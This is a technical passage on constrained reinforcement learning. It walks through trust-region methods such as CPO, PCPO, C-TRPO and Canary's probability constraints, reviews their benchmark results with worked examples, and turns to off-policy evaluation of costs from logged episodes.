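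The bound is loose because the horizon is long. The question-answering controller has at most four rounds and no discounting, so the same argument gives 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 in place of γ/(1 − γ)². If the KL limit holds in each round separately, the factor multiplying M_C is only 0.85, and an update with M_C = 0.02 overshoots by at most 1.7 percentage points (own arithmetic). That bound would be useful for a 10% limit on errors but not for a 1% limit.

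Both versions of the update assume exact values of J_C(π) and the advantages. A real algorithm estimates them from a batch of episodes and a critic, and the bound doesn't account for error from either source. If the batch has an error rate of 8% and the true rate is 10%, the algorithm computes the bound from a cost that is two percentage points too low. M_C is also a maximum over all states, including those that the batch never reached, so no one can check the bound from the data.

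### Solving the update

Even with perfect estimates, the trust-region problem is too expensive to solve exactly for a neural network. CPO approximates it for a small change x in the parameters. Let g be the gradient of the surrogate reward, b the gradient of the surrogate cost, and v = J_C(π) − d the current violation, which is negative if the policy is within its limit. The KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at x = 0, so its leading term is quadratic, with a matrix H known as the *Fisher information matrix*. The problem becomes

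maximise gᵀx subject to v + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

Its solution has the form

x = (1/λ) · H⁻¹(g − νb),

where λ and ν are the *dual variables*, or Lagrange multipliers, of the KL limit and the cost limit. The second one, ν, is the price of cost in units of reward, the same role that a penalty weight plays. CPO works it out afresh at each update.

For a single cost limit there is a closed formula. Let q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b. If the ordinary TRPO step, √(2δ/q) · H⁻¹g, meets the cost limit, it is the answer and ν is zero. Otherwise both limits bind, and

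λ = √( (q − r²/s) / (2δ − v²/s) ), ν = (r + λv)/s.

(The appendix of Achiam and colleagues omits the factor ½ in the KL limit, so anyone who copies its formula has to write 2δ for δ.)

H has a row and a column for every parameter. The policy for the simulated humanoid in the 2017 experiments had about 9,000 parameters, so H has about 9,000² = 81 million entries. CPO avoids inverting H by using *conjugate gradients*, an iterative method that approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b from products of H with vectors.

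The approximate solution may still violate the cost and KL limits. A *backtracking line search* checks the proposed step using the surrogate cost and KL divergence without their linear and quadratic approximations, and shortens the step until it satisfies both limits. This check uses the same batch as the proposal, so it catches approximation errors but not errors from an unrepresentative batch.

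Sometimes no step can pass. Within the trust region, the cost can fall by at most √(2δs), and if v is larger than that, the policy cannot get back within its limit in one update. CPO then ignores the reward and takes a *recovery step*, which lowers the cost as fast as the trust region allows:

x = −√(2δ/s) · H⁻¹b.

A line search follows here too.

### A two-parameter example

Take the controller's decision from the earlier table, with the same probabilities and advantages. Let two parameters change the probabilities in proportion to 0.6, 0.3·exp(x₁) and 0.1·exp(x₂), so that x₁ favours the guide answer and x₂ favours another round. The gradients are each action's probability times its advantage:

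g = (0.03, −0.09), b = (−0.0165, −0.0105)

H has 0.21 and 0.09 on its diagonal and −0.03 elsewhere, so H⁻¹g = (0, −1) and H⁻¹b = (−0.10, −0.15). This gives q = 0.09, r = 0.0105 and s = 0.003225. The current error rate at this decision is 15.5%, and δ is 0.01. The table shows the proposed step for three limits, calculated for this report.

| Limit on errors | Type of step | (x₁, x₂) | Predicted error | Actual error | Actual KL |
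|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | TRPO step | (0, −0.471) | 15.99% | 15.91% | 0.0077 |
| 15% | Both limits bind | (0.308, −0.007) | 15.00% | 14.97% | 0.0107 |
| 14% | Recovery | (0.249, 0.374) | 14.70% | 14.67% | 0.0105 |

With a limit of 16%, the controller can make a few more errors, and the update saves money by asking for fewer further rounds. With a limit of 15%, it has to reduce errors, so it moves probability from the base answer to the guide answer, which costs nothing, and hardly changes how often it asks for another round. The dual variable ν is 6.6, so the update treats one wrong answer as equivalent to 6.6 cents. The update cannot meet a limit of 14%, because the trust region lets the error rate fall by only 0.8 percentage points. The recovery step therefore asks for more rounds regardless of the expense.

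In the last two rows the actual KL divergence is slightly above 0.01, so the line search has to shorten the step. With the 15% limit, cutting the step by 4% satisfies both the KL and error-rate limits, but cutting it by 20% leaves the error rate at 15.08%, and shorter steps are worse. An implementation that shortens the step by 20% each time would never find an acceptable one, so it needs another rule, such as accepting any step that lowers the cost of a policy already over its limit.

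### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks with simulated robots. In Circle, the robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it earns reward for collecting apples and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it touches. The robots were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid; the humanoid did only Circle. The cost limits ranged from 0.1 bombs per episode to a total cost of 10, with δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995.

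At that discount factor, the multiplier in the worst-case bound is about 5,600. An ant in the Circle task runs for 500 steps, so its discounted cost is at most 184, even if it spends the whole episode outside the strip. The bound exceeds this maximum once M_C passes about 0.03 (own arithmetic), so the theorem does not explain why the robots stayed near their limits in these experiments.

The main comparison was with primal-dual optimisation, which also puts a price ν on cost but adjusts it gradually:

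ν_new = max(0, ν + α(J_C(π) − d)).

Primal-dual optimisation raises the Lagrange multiplier on the cost while the policy is over its limit and lowers it while the policy is under. It was compared with CPO using the same trust region and line search. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five environments, and almost exactly on it in the two with the point mass. Primal-dual optimisation usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. In Ant-Circle, the robot seemed to respect the limit until it learned to run, at around iteration 350, and then its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at a very high value of 1,000 kept the point mass safe but could substantially reduce its reward.

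The baseline was simple, with a constant learning rate α. Later versions oscillate less because they adjust the multiplier with a PID controller, a standard control-engineering method that also reacts to how fast the violation is changing. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still warns that a policy may break its limits while the multiplier is adapting.

A second comparison used TRPO with a fixed penalty weight of 1, 5 or 50. In Ant-Circle, policies trained with a weight of 1 maximised reward at an enormous cost, while those trained with a weight of 5 avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward. Any useful weights therefore lay in a narrow range, which the experimenter would have had to find by trial. This illustrates the earlier argument for stating a limit instead of a weight, but one reported environment and three weights don't show how narrow the range usually is.

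The experiments also used *cost shaping*, which adds a safety margin to the cost. In all environments except Point-Gather, the algorithm constrained the ordinary cost plus the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, as predicted by a model learned during training. The costs reported for those environments in the comparison with primal-dual optimisation include this added term. In a separate test that measured the ordinary cost, shaping made up for almost all of CPO's approximation error, although CPO came close to the limit without it.

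The appendix shows that CPO depends heavily on its cost estimates. The method for estimating advantages has a setting between 0 and 1 that determines how far it relies on the costs of later steps in the episode instead of on the critic. At 1, the estimated cost gradient was much too large for the more complex robots, and CPO took unsafe steps. CPO behaved well at 0.5 and nearly as well at 0.92. The worst-case bound does not cover this kind of estimation error.

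### Projecting back onto the limit

CPO's recovery step gives up on reward whenever the limit is out of reach. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, replace the single constrained step with two simpler ones. Their algorithm, PCPO, first takes an ordinary TRPO step and ignores the cost. If the result breaks the linearised cost limit, PCPO moves to the closest policy that meets it. "Closest" can mean the smallest KL divergence or the smallest distance between the parameters, and the two lead to different policies. With the KL version, the whole update is

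x = √(2δ/q) · H⁻¹g − max(0, ( √(2δ/q)·r + v )/s ) · H⁻¹b.

PCPO needs neither a line search nor a separate recovery step. For the controller with a limit of 15%, its step is (0.309, −0.009), almost the same as CPO's. With a limit of 14%, its step is (0.619, 0.456), which lowers the error rate to 13.96% in one update, whereas CPO's recovery step lowers it only to 14.67%. But the KL divergence of PCPO's step is 0.043, more than four times δ (own arithmetic). The projection can move the step outside the trust region, and moves it further outside when the current violation is larger.

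Yang and colleagues prove the same worst-case bound for PCPO as for CPO when the current policy meets its limit. When it doesn't, δ in the bound becomes δ + v²/(2s), which is 0.045 in the example with the 14% limit. PCPO recovers faster by taking larger steps, but the surrogate is least reliable for large steps, so its predictions about the new policy are more likely to be wrong.

Yang and colleagues compared PCPO with earlier methods on two of the robot tasks and two traffic-control tasks with fairness limits. They report that PCPO had, on average, 3.5 times fewer constraint violations and about 15% more reward. In a later benchmark by other researchers, however, PCPO obtained less reward than CPO on seven of eight tasks.

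### Trust regions that contain only safe policies

That benchmark comes from Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, who change the shape of the trust region itself. In CPO, the cost limit has no effect until a step would cross it, so the policy can head straight for the limit and overshoot because of a noisy estimate. Their algorithm, C-TRPO, adds a barrier to the KL divergence:

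D + β·B ≤ δ,

where B grows as the new policy uses up the remaining slack, d − J_C(π). For a logarithmic barrier, let u be the share of the slack that the update would use, according to the surrogate cost. Then

B = −u − ln(1 − u),

which is 0 at u = 0 and rises to infinity at u = 1. No finite δ admits a policy whose surrogate cost reaches the limit. With β = 1 and δ = 0.01, one update can use at most 13.5% of the slack. In the controller example with a limit of 16%, this would cap the predicted error at 15.57%, where CPO goes to 15.99% (own arithmetic).

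The policy can still get arbitrarily close to the cost limit over many updates, because the barrier moves with it. A fixed barrier in the objective would keep the policy permanently away from the limit and lower its reward. As β shrinks to zero, C-TRPO becomes CPO.

The guarantee of "only safe policies" strictly holds only for an idealised version that uses each candidate's true cost. In that version, a policy that starts safe stays safe. Milosevic and colleagues also prove convergence to the best safe policy, assuming infinitely small steps, exact gradients and a sufficiently flexible policy. The practical algorithm uses the surrogate cost, so its worst-case violation has a bound like CPO's. The barrier lowers this bound by using up part of δ, but using up half only reduces the factor for γ = 0.99 from 1,400 to 990 (own arithmetic).

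When C-TRPO's policy leaves the safe set, the method minimises the cost within an ordinary KL trust region, as CPO does. It resumes maximising reward only once the cost is 20% below the limit. Without this extra margin, which the paper calls hysteresis, a policy that starts out unsafe can get stuck at the limit.

The benchmark had eight simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard test suite, with a cost limit of 25, ten million training steps and five runs per algorithm. Besides the final reward and cost, it measured *cost regret*, the total amount by which the policies exceeded the limit during training. The table gives each algorithm's reward / final cost / cost regret for five of the tasks.

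| Task | CPO | PCPO | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,107 / 25.1 / 1,324 | 1,710 / 17.7 / 251 | 3,099 / 18.8 / 244 |
| Hopper | 1,696 / 25.7 / 3,568 | 1,285 / 27.8 / 1,423 | 1,669 / 20.4 / 1,056 |
| RacecarCircle | 29.8 / 23.1 / 2,247 | 6.9 / 15.8 / 4,060 | 30.3 / 21.7 / 1,466 |
| PointGoal | 20.4 / 28.2 / 2,532 | 18.8 / 28.9 / 2,674 | 20.9 / 29.6 / 2,460 |
| CarButton | 1.1 / 33.5 / 6,067 | 0.1 / 41.4 / 7,334 | 1.0 / 36.8 / 6,300 |

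C-TRPO earned about as much reward as CPO and had lower cost regret on six of the eight tasks. The improvement was large where the robot only had to keep its speed down, as in Ant and Hopper, and small or absent in most of the navigation tasks. C-TRPO's final cost was above 25 on three tasks, and CPO's was above 25 on five. The paper calls C-TRPO safe based on an average over all tasks, which hides the three where its cost was above 25.

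The new trust region accounts for some of C-TRPO's reduction in cost regret. In a separate test, C-TRPO without hysteresis still had lower cost regret than CPO with hysteresis. Noise in the cost critic weakened the effect, and on the Ant task, cost regret rose with the amount of added noise.

### Cheaper successors

CPO, PCPO and C-TRPO all need the matrix H, at least through conjugate gradients. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) calls this kind of computation prohibitive at scale, which matters for language models with billions of parameters. The usual alternative is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a 2017 method that drops the explicit KL limit and clips the importance ratio in its objective, so it needs only an ordinary gradient method.

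Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, apply this idea to C-TRPO. Their algorithm, C3PO, adds a penalty to the PPO objective whenever the surrogate cost rises by more than a set fraction of the slack, 5% in the experiments. The penalty is also defined for unsafe policies, so C3PO needs no separate recovery step. In theory, a penalty of this form can reproduce the solution of the constrained problem exactly if its weight is large enough. The required weight depends on the problem, so the method again needs a penalty weight, although the cost limit still determines where the penalty begins.

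C3PO was tested on the same eight tasks. In the four locomotion tasks, its final costs were between 1 and 15, far below the limit, and it earned more reward than C-TRPO in two of them. In two of the navigation tasks, CarButton and PointGoal, C3PO earned the highest reward of the compared algorithms, which included CPO and C-TRPO, but its final costs were 53.4 and 37.9, above the limit of 25. The paper's claim of tighter constraint enforcement is based on averages over the tasks and does not hold for these two.

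With all of these changes to the geometry, the limit still applies to the average cost. *CAPSULE* (2026) criticises CPO and PCPO for this and for the amount of computation they require, and bases its alternative on control theory. In Canary, Tangri and Calliess keep CPO's trust region but replace the average-cost limit with their Cantelli condition.

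## Putting probability and tail constraints into the trust-region update

Tangri and Calliess's algorithm, Canary, uses a Cantelli condition that limits the mean and variance of an episode's cost. CPO's surrogate works only for an expected sum of per-step costs, so it applies to the mean but not to the variance.

### The squared cost as a sum over steps

The variance is E[C²] − m², so Canary needs a surrogate for E[C²], the *second moment* of the cost. In an episode of three steps with costs 3, 1 and 4, the total is 8 and its square is 64, but the squares of the separate costs add up to 26. The other 38 comes from products of costs at different steps, and no single step contains both factors.

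The solution is to keep track of y, the cost accumulated before the current step. A step with cost c raises the total from y to y + c, so it raises the square of the total by (y + c)² − y² = c² + 2yc. These increases add up to the square of the final total (own arithmetic):

| Step | y | c | c² + 2yc | Square of the total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 16 |
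| 3 | 4 | 4 | 48 | 64 |

If the same costs came in the order 4, 1, 3, the cost of 3 would contribute 39 instead of 9. The contribution depends on earlier costs, so the ordinary state and action do not determine it. Canary adds y to the state, which makes c² + 2yc a valid CMDP cost with its own critic. A policy with access to y can also become more careful as the total approaches d.

With a discount factor γ for costs, y is the discounted total so far and the new cost at step t is γ^t c² + 2yc, so the state must also include γ^t. For γ = 0.5, the episode above has a discounted total of 4.5 and new costs of 9, 6.5 and 32. The discounted sum of these new costs is 9 + 3.25 + 8 = 20.25, which equals 4.5² (own arithmetic).

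The remaining term, m², is the square of an average over episodes, which equals the average product of the costs of two independent episodes. Nothing added to the state of one episode can supply the cost of the other, so m² has no per-step form. Canary instead squares CPO's surrogate for the mean.

### The surrogate and its two limits

Writing out the squared form of the Cantelli condition gives

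B(π) = (1/ε − 1)·E[C²] + 2dm − m²/ε − d² ≤ 0.

A policy with m = 30 and σ = 10 has E[C²] = 1,000. With d = 100 and ε = 0.02, the four terms sum to 49,000 + 6,000 − 45,000 − 10,000 = 0 (my calculation), so the policy is exactly at the limit. The earlier condition, m + 7σ ≤ 100, gives the same result, since 30 + 7 × 10 = 100.

The surrogate for B uses the same formula, with CPO's surrogates in place of E[C²] and m. At each update, Canary solves

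maximise the surrogate reward subject to surrogate B ≤ 0, surrogate mean ≤ d and D ≤ δ.

Canary uses CPO's approximations and line search, but its two cost limits create four cases: neither limit binds, only the first does, only the second does, or both do. Each case has a closed-form solution, and Canary takes the best step that satisfies every limit.

The terms of B largely cancel, so its gradient is sensitive to errors in the critics. Suppose that m = 30 and a policy change adds a small amount to the cost of every episode. Per unit of added cost, the second moment raises B by 2,940 and the terms in m lower it by 2,800, for a net increase of 140. If the critic for the squared cost underestimates the second-moment increase by 5%, the estimated change in B becomes −7, and the update treats a higher-cost policy as safer (own arithmetic). The limit on the mean would not prevent this, because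 a mean of 30 is far below 100. Changes in variance at a fixed mean avoid this problem because they affect only the second moment.

Tangri and Calliess measured the noise of critic-based estimates, the kind a practical algorithm would use, on IcyLake, one of their test environments. As ε shrank, the relative variance of the estimates of both the constraint value and its gradient grew for the indicator and CVaR constraints but stayed flat for Cantelli's. This agrees with their theory, though the theory covers only estimates without a critic.

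### When the limits are out of reach

Sometimes no policy in the trust region satisfies both cost limits. Canary therefore has two recovery steps where CPO has one.

| What one update can reach | What Canary does |
|---|---|
| Both cost limits | Maximises reward within both limits |
| The mean limit but not the Cantelli limit | Minimises B while keeping the mean within d |
| Not even the mean limit | Minimises the mean cost |

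The mean has to come first because a mean far above d can satisfy the squared Cantelli condition. An algorithm that minimised B alone could push an unsafe policy further over the limit.

Suppose d = 100 and a policy's cost has a mean of 130 at the start and a standard deviation of 10 throughout training. Canary first lowers the mean. At 95 the policy meets the mean limit, but B is still 4,875, so Canary still leaves the reward out of its updates. It starts to maximise reward only once a single update can bring B to 0 or below, which happens at a mean not far above 30 (own arithmetic). A policy whose costs vary this much therefore spends most of its early training in recovery.

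### What the worst-case bound covers

Tangri and Calliess extend CPO's worst-case bound to the Cantelli condition. M_C has the same meaning as in CPO's bound, and M₂ is the same quantity for the per-step version of the squared cost. If the update satisfies both surrogate limits, and costs are non-negative, then

B(π′) ≤ K · [ (1/ε − 1)·M₂ + 2d·M_C + (2/ε)·M_C·(m + M_C/(1 − γ)) ], where K = √(2δ)·γ/(1 − γ)²

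and m is the current policy's mean cost. The three terms in the bracket come from the surrogate's error in E[C²], in m and in m². The mean can exceed d by at most K·M_C, as in CPO.

K is the factor from CPO's bound, about 1,400 for δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. Let m = 30, d = 100 and ε = 0.02, and suppose M_C is only 0.01 and M₂ is 0.6. B can then reach about 87,000. If the mean stays at 30, this allows a standard deviation of 43 instead of 10, and Cantelli's inequality then guarantees only a violation rate below 28% (own arithmetic).

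The theorem assumes bounded costs and exact values for the advantages and moments, and it does not cover the recovery steps. Its bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and the experiments use γ = 1 for costs, so it gives no finite bound for any policy in those experiments. The argument for finite episodes, applied above to the four-round controller, would replace γ/(1 − γ)² with T(T − 1)/2 for an episode of T steps. For 200 steps this is 19,900, about twice the original factor at γ = 0.99 (own arithmetic).

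None of the three kinds of update guarantees that the new policy meets the probability constraint. A corollary uses Cantelli's inequality in the other direction to establish something weaker. At ε = 0.02, a policy must violate the constraint if its mean cost exceeds d by more than σ/7. Canary avoids this region of certain violation if it can reach the mean limit and the new policy's σ is at least 7K·M_C. This is weak safety, because a policy outside the region can still violate the constraint. The condition on σ also becomes easier to satisfy as costs become more variable.

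### Canary's experiments

The September 2026 version of the paper tests Canary in three simulated environments with ε = 0.02. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot has to run forward on a limited battery, and an episode is bad if the robot uses more than 150 units of energy. In PointGoal, a robot has to reach a random target while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 100. IcyLake is a four-by-four grid where each visit to an icy tile adds 1 to the cost, and the limit is 5.5.

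The comparison includes ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, and CPO with the indicator cost. CPPO adds a CVaR constraint to PPO through a Lagrange multiplier. CVaR-CPO puts a CVaR constraint into a trust-region update and uses a critic that predicts the distribution of future cost rather than only its average. Tangri and Calliess trained each method with 30 random seeds and averaged the results over the second half of training. A seed counts as safe if its average violation rate over that period is at most 2%. Each cell gives the violation rate / share of safe seeds / reward.

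| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2% / 100% / 81 | 1.1% / 87% / 4.0 | 1.6% / 87% / 0.67 |
| CPO (indicator) | 3.0% / 0% / 203 | 6.0% / 0% / 12.1 | 4.1% / 7% / 0.96 |
| CPPO | 4.8% / 3% / 48 | 4.5% / 47% / 7.3 | 35.4% / 0% / 1.00 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% / 0% / 123 | 1.5% / 87% / 6.4 | 2.0% / 53% / 0.93 |
| PPO | 69.4% / 0% / 1,321 | 51.2% / 0% / 69.0 | 30.8% / 0% / 1.00 |

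Canary had the lowest violation rate in every environment, and no other method had a higher share of safe seeds. Its violation rate also fluctuated least during the second half of training. But its reward was lower in most of the comparisons. On EcoAnt its reward was 81, which is 40% of CPO's 203, and its violation rate was a tenth of the 2% limit. CPO exceeded the limit by one percentage point on average, enough for every seed to count as unsafe. With a stricter target, such as 1%, CPO might have met the 2% limit and still earned more than 81, but the comparison did not include this.

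On PointGoal, Canary and CVaR-CPO had the same share of safe seeds, but CVaR-CPO had the higher mean reward, 6.4 (standard error 2.0) against 4.0 (standard error 0.6). The difference of 2.4 is only slightly larger than its own standard error of about 2.1 (own calculation). Canary had the lower violation rate, but an operator who only needs to stay below 2% has no clear reason to prefer it there. The choice is harder on IcyLake, where 87% of Canary's seeds were safe, against 53% of CVaR-CPO's, but Canary earned 28% less reward. CVaR-CPO's average violation rate was at the limit, so small differences between seeds determined which of them counted as safe.

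Careless tuning does not seem to explain CPPO's poor results. Tangri and Calliess searched for the best settings only for CPPO, while Canary, CPO and CVaR-CPO used CPO's default trust region. On IcyLake, all 12 CPPO settings they tried gave violation rates between 32% and 37%. On EcoAnt, the best setting still had about twice the permitted rate.

### Where the safety margin comes from

Canary had low violation rates, but it did not meet the Cantelli condition in two environments, EcoAnt and PointGoal. In both, every seed had an average B above zero in the second half of training. The cost limit ended up 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations above the mean cost in these tasks, while the condition requires 7. Cantelli's inequality therefore can't certify a 2% violation rate for the typical policies there. They were safe in practice because their costs had a lighter tail than the worst case the inequality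 allows.

The tail was still far heavier than a Gaussian tail, so assuming a Gaussian understated the violation rate by up to six orders of magnitude. Other methods that assume Gaussian costs may underestimate violations too. One of them is WCSAC, an off-policy algorithm that Tangri and Calliess left out of their on-policy comparison.

Canary may also have lost some reward because it violated its own limit. Whenever one update can't bring B down to zero, Canary minimises B and ignores the reward. It lost reward for a different reason on IcyLake, where 22 of the 30 seeds met the Cantelli condition with slack and so earned less reward than even this strict condition would have allowed.

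Tangri and Calliess varied ε in a separate IcyLake test with a cost limit of 15 and 500 seeds. The actual violation rate settled at between a quarter and a half of ε. An operator could compensate by choosing a larger ε than required, but this would give up the formal guarantee. The right correction also depends on the task, since the actual rate on EcoAnt was a tenth of ε.

### Limits on the worst step

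Adding memory to the state also works for limits on the cost of a single step. In *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) aim to keep the largest single-step cost of an episode below a limit w with high probability. This maximum can be written as a sum if the state includes the largest cost so far and each step adds only the amount by which its cost exceeds that value. For the costs 3, 1 and 4, the amounts added are 3, 0 and 1, which sum to the maximum of 4 (own arithmetic).

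An earlier method, SCPO, limited only the average of this maximum, which leaves single episodes free to exceed w. The newer algorithm, ASCPO, uses the condition

mean + k × variance ≤ w,

where both the mean and the variance refer to the episode's largest cost, and k is a number that the user chooses. Zhao and colleagues show that the share of episodes above w is then at most 1/(1 + k²ψ), where ψ is the smallest variance that any policy has. This agrees with Cantelli's inequality with a margin of k times the variance.

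Using the variance instead of the standard deviation makes the k needed for a given violation rate depend on ψ. For a violation rate of at most 2%, k has to be 7 if ψ is 1, but 70 if ψ is 0.01. With k = 7 and ψ = 0.01, the formula guarantees only that at most 67% of episodes exceed w (own arithmetic). The user has to choose k without knowing ψ, and the guarantee is weakest when some policies have very consistent costs. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless report that ASCPO handled limits on single steps significantly better than existing methods in simulated robot-locomotion tasks.

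### Tightening the limit with backoffs

Canary and ASCPO use the variance to build a safety margin into the constraint. Petsagkourakis and colleagues instead add a margin, called a backoff, that is adjusted separately. If a physical constraint requires g ≤ 0, their algorithm trains with g + b ≤ 0, where b is the backoff.

The algorithm first trains a policy without backoffs. It then simulates episodes to measure how far each constrained quantity rises above its average at each time step, and takes a high quantile of that spread as the initial backoffs. Next, it multiplies the backoffs by a scaling factor for each constraint and retrains the policy, searching for the factors that bring the lower confidence bound on the probability of safety as close as possible to the target. Because every trial requires retraining, the search uses Bayesian optimisation, which selects each new trial using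 a statistical model fitted to the earlier ones. In the experiments, the search needed at most 13 iterations, each starting from the previous policy.

The test case was a simulated bioreactor that produces phycocyanin, a natural pigment. It had two versions. The first used known equations with uncertain parameters, and the second used a model learned from eight episodes of data. The table shows the share of 1,000 simulated episodes that satisfied all constraints, and the final product concentration.

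| Version | Target | Safe without backoffs | Safe with backoffs | Product without | Product with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known equations | 99% | 51% | 100% | 0.167 | 0.163 |
| Learned model | 95% | 24% | 97% | 0.171 | 0.153 |

Safety reduced the product by about 2% in the first version and 11% in the second (own arithmetic).

The paper proposes backoffs as an addition to existing methods, although its own algorithm uses a penalty and an ordinary policy gradient, with no trust region. For CPO with an indicator cost, the equivalent would be to lower ε until the measured violation rate meets the real target. This could correct a steady overshoot such as CPO's on EcoAnt, but it would not make the updates less noisy, since a lower ε leaves fewer bad episodes to learn from.

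### Controlling the penalty

The remaining approach is close to the PID version of primal-dual optimisation mentioned earlier, but for a probability constraint. Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, set the penalty weight λ from the current error Δ, which is the required probability of safety minus the actual one, and from the running sum I of past errors:

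λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I),

where K_P and K_I are constants and I can't fall below zero. The first term alone is a penalty method and reacts immediately. The second alone is primal-dual optimisation, also called the Lagrangian method, and continues to grow until the policy meets the limit.

Probability constraints cause a problem for the running sum because the error can be large in one direction but only tiny in the other. Suppose the required probability of safety is 99.9%, and an early policy is safe in only half of its episodes. Ten updates at that level raise I by about 5. Once the policy is perfectly safe, the error is −0.001, so I takes about 5,000 updates to return to its starting value (own arithmetic). In the meantime, λ is too high and the policy is too cautious.

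The algorithm, SPIL, therefore leaves large errors out of the running sum. In the experiments, errors above 0.2 did not count, errors between 0.05 and 0.2 counted at 30%, and smaller ones counted in full. When training started from deliberately unsafe policies under the 99.9% requirement, leaving out this rule led to perfectly safe policies with poor rewards, and including it removed the problem.

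In the main test, a simulated car had to follow another closely without coming within two metres of it. Averaged over five runs, SPIL met both a 90% and a 99.9% requirement and earned more reward than the Lagrangian method, while fixed penalties with weights of 12 and 80 missed both. When Peng and colleagues varied SPIL's constants under the 90% requirement, 6 of the 13 settings averaged slightly below 90%, with the lowest at 88.2%.

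SPIL also needs a differentiable model of the environment. It replaces the indicator with a smooth curve so that it can use the model to calculate how a small change in the policy affects the probability of safety. In the car-following task, this version learned at least five times faster than one that used PPO to estimate the gradient.

Backoffs and SPIL's rule for λ need only an estimate of how often episodes fail, so they would also work for the question-answering controller. But that estimate has to be accurate after every policy change. SPIL used 4,096 simulated episodes per update, and at a violation rate of 0.1% only about four of them would be bad (own arithmetic). Running the controller on each new question costs money, which makes its old logs more valuable.

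## Estimating values from another policy's data

An operator who wants to reuse old logs has to correct them for the difference between the behaviour policy μ and the target policy π. At a single decision, one importance ratio was enough. An episode has a ratio for every step,

w_t = π(a_t|s_t) / μ(a_t|s_t),

and the product W = w₀w₁w₂… is the probability of the whole episode under π divided by its probability under μ. The environment's transition probabilities appear in both and cancel, so nobody needs to know them. If C is the total cost of an episode, the average of W·C over the log is an unbiased estimate of J_C(π): it is right on average over all the logs that μ could have produced. As with a single decision, μ must not rule out any action that π can take. Below, V and Q stand for values of cost, but all the formulas work for reward too.

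### Weighting whole episodes and single steps

Suppose μ chooses between two actions 50/50 and π chooses them 60/40. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, and their average square under μ is 1.04. Over T such steps, the average square of W, its *second moment*, is 1.04^T, which is about 50 after 100 steps and 2,500 after 200. The average of W stays at 1, but the median falls to 0.13 after 100 steps and 0.02 after 200. Most logged episodes then contribute very little to the estimate, and a few dominate it. By a common rule of thumb, n weighted episodes give about as precise an estimate as n/E[W²] fresh episodes from π, so 1,000 logged episodes of 100 steps are equivalent to about 20 fresh ones (own arithmetic). In *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) named the problem after this exponential growth.

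The question-answering controller has at most four rounds, but its ratios can be larger. If the probability of another round is 0.1 under μ and 0.4 under π, only one logged question in 1,000 reaches the fourth round, and its weight there is 4³ = 64 (own arithmetic).

Part of the noise is unnecessary. A cost at step t can't depend on actions taken later, so the later ratios don't need to multiply it. *Per-step weighting* uses only the product up to that step, W_t = w₀…w_t:

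estimate of J_C(π) = average over episodes of Σ γ^t W_t c_t.

This estimator is still unbiased and usually less noisy, but Jiang and Li (2015) warn in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that its variance, too, easily grows exponentially with episode length.

Weighted estimates can also take impossible values, as *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) points out. If one of 50 logged questions has a weight of 64 and ends in a wrong answer, the estimated error rate is at least 128% (own arithmetic). *Self-normalised* weighting avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes, but it introduces a bias that disappears as the log grows. Jiang and Li describe its per-step version as the most practical of the pure importance-sampling estimates.

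### Adding a critic

A *doubly robust* estimator combines the ratios with a critic. Let Q̂ be the critic's estimate of the expected future cost of an action, and let V̂(s) be the average of Q̂(s,a) over the actions of π. Starting from the end of the episode, where Z is zero, the estimator works backwards:

Z_t = V̂(s_t) + w_t · ( c_t + γZ_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t,a_t) ).

The doubly robust estimator starts from the critic's prediction, Q̂, and uses the logged data to correct the critic's error. If the critic is accurate, the correction is small, so a large importance ratio adds less variance. If the critic is wrong, the estimate is noisier but still unbiased. With Q̂ = 0, the estimator reduces to per-step importance weighting.

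The name "doubly robust" comes from problems where the behaviour policy μ is unknown and the ratios also have to be estimated. The estimator then converges to the right answer if either the ratios or the critic is correct. A controller can record its own action probabilities, so the only benefit in that case is lower variance.

To keep the estimate unbiased, Jiang and Li require that the episodes in the formula not be used to fit the critic or choose π. A policy-optimisation algorithm normally breaks this condition, because it chooses π by searching for a policy that looks good on the same log.

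The critic also removes only the variance from the random choice of action and leaves the variance from the environment. This makes it nearly useless for the controller. In the earlier example, μ was (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), π was (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), and the three actions led to errors 20%, 10% and 5% of the time. Plain importance sampling has a variance of 0.128 per question, and a doubly robust estimator with a perfect critic has a variance of 0.127 (own arithmetic). Almost all the variance comes from whether a particular answer turns out to be right, which a critic can't predict from the error probabilities alone.

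### Retrace

The critic itself has to come from the log. Algorithms usually train it on *temporal differences*. A temporal difference is the gap between the critic's estimate at one step and the cost of that step plus its estimate at the next. Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, write several methods as versions of one update:

new Q(s₀,a₀) = Q(s₀,a₀) + E_μ[ Σ γ^t (k₁…k_t) · ( c_t + γ Σ_a π(a|s_{t+1}) Q(s_{t+1},a) − Q(s_t,a_t) ) ].

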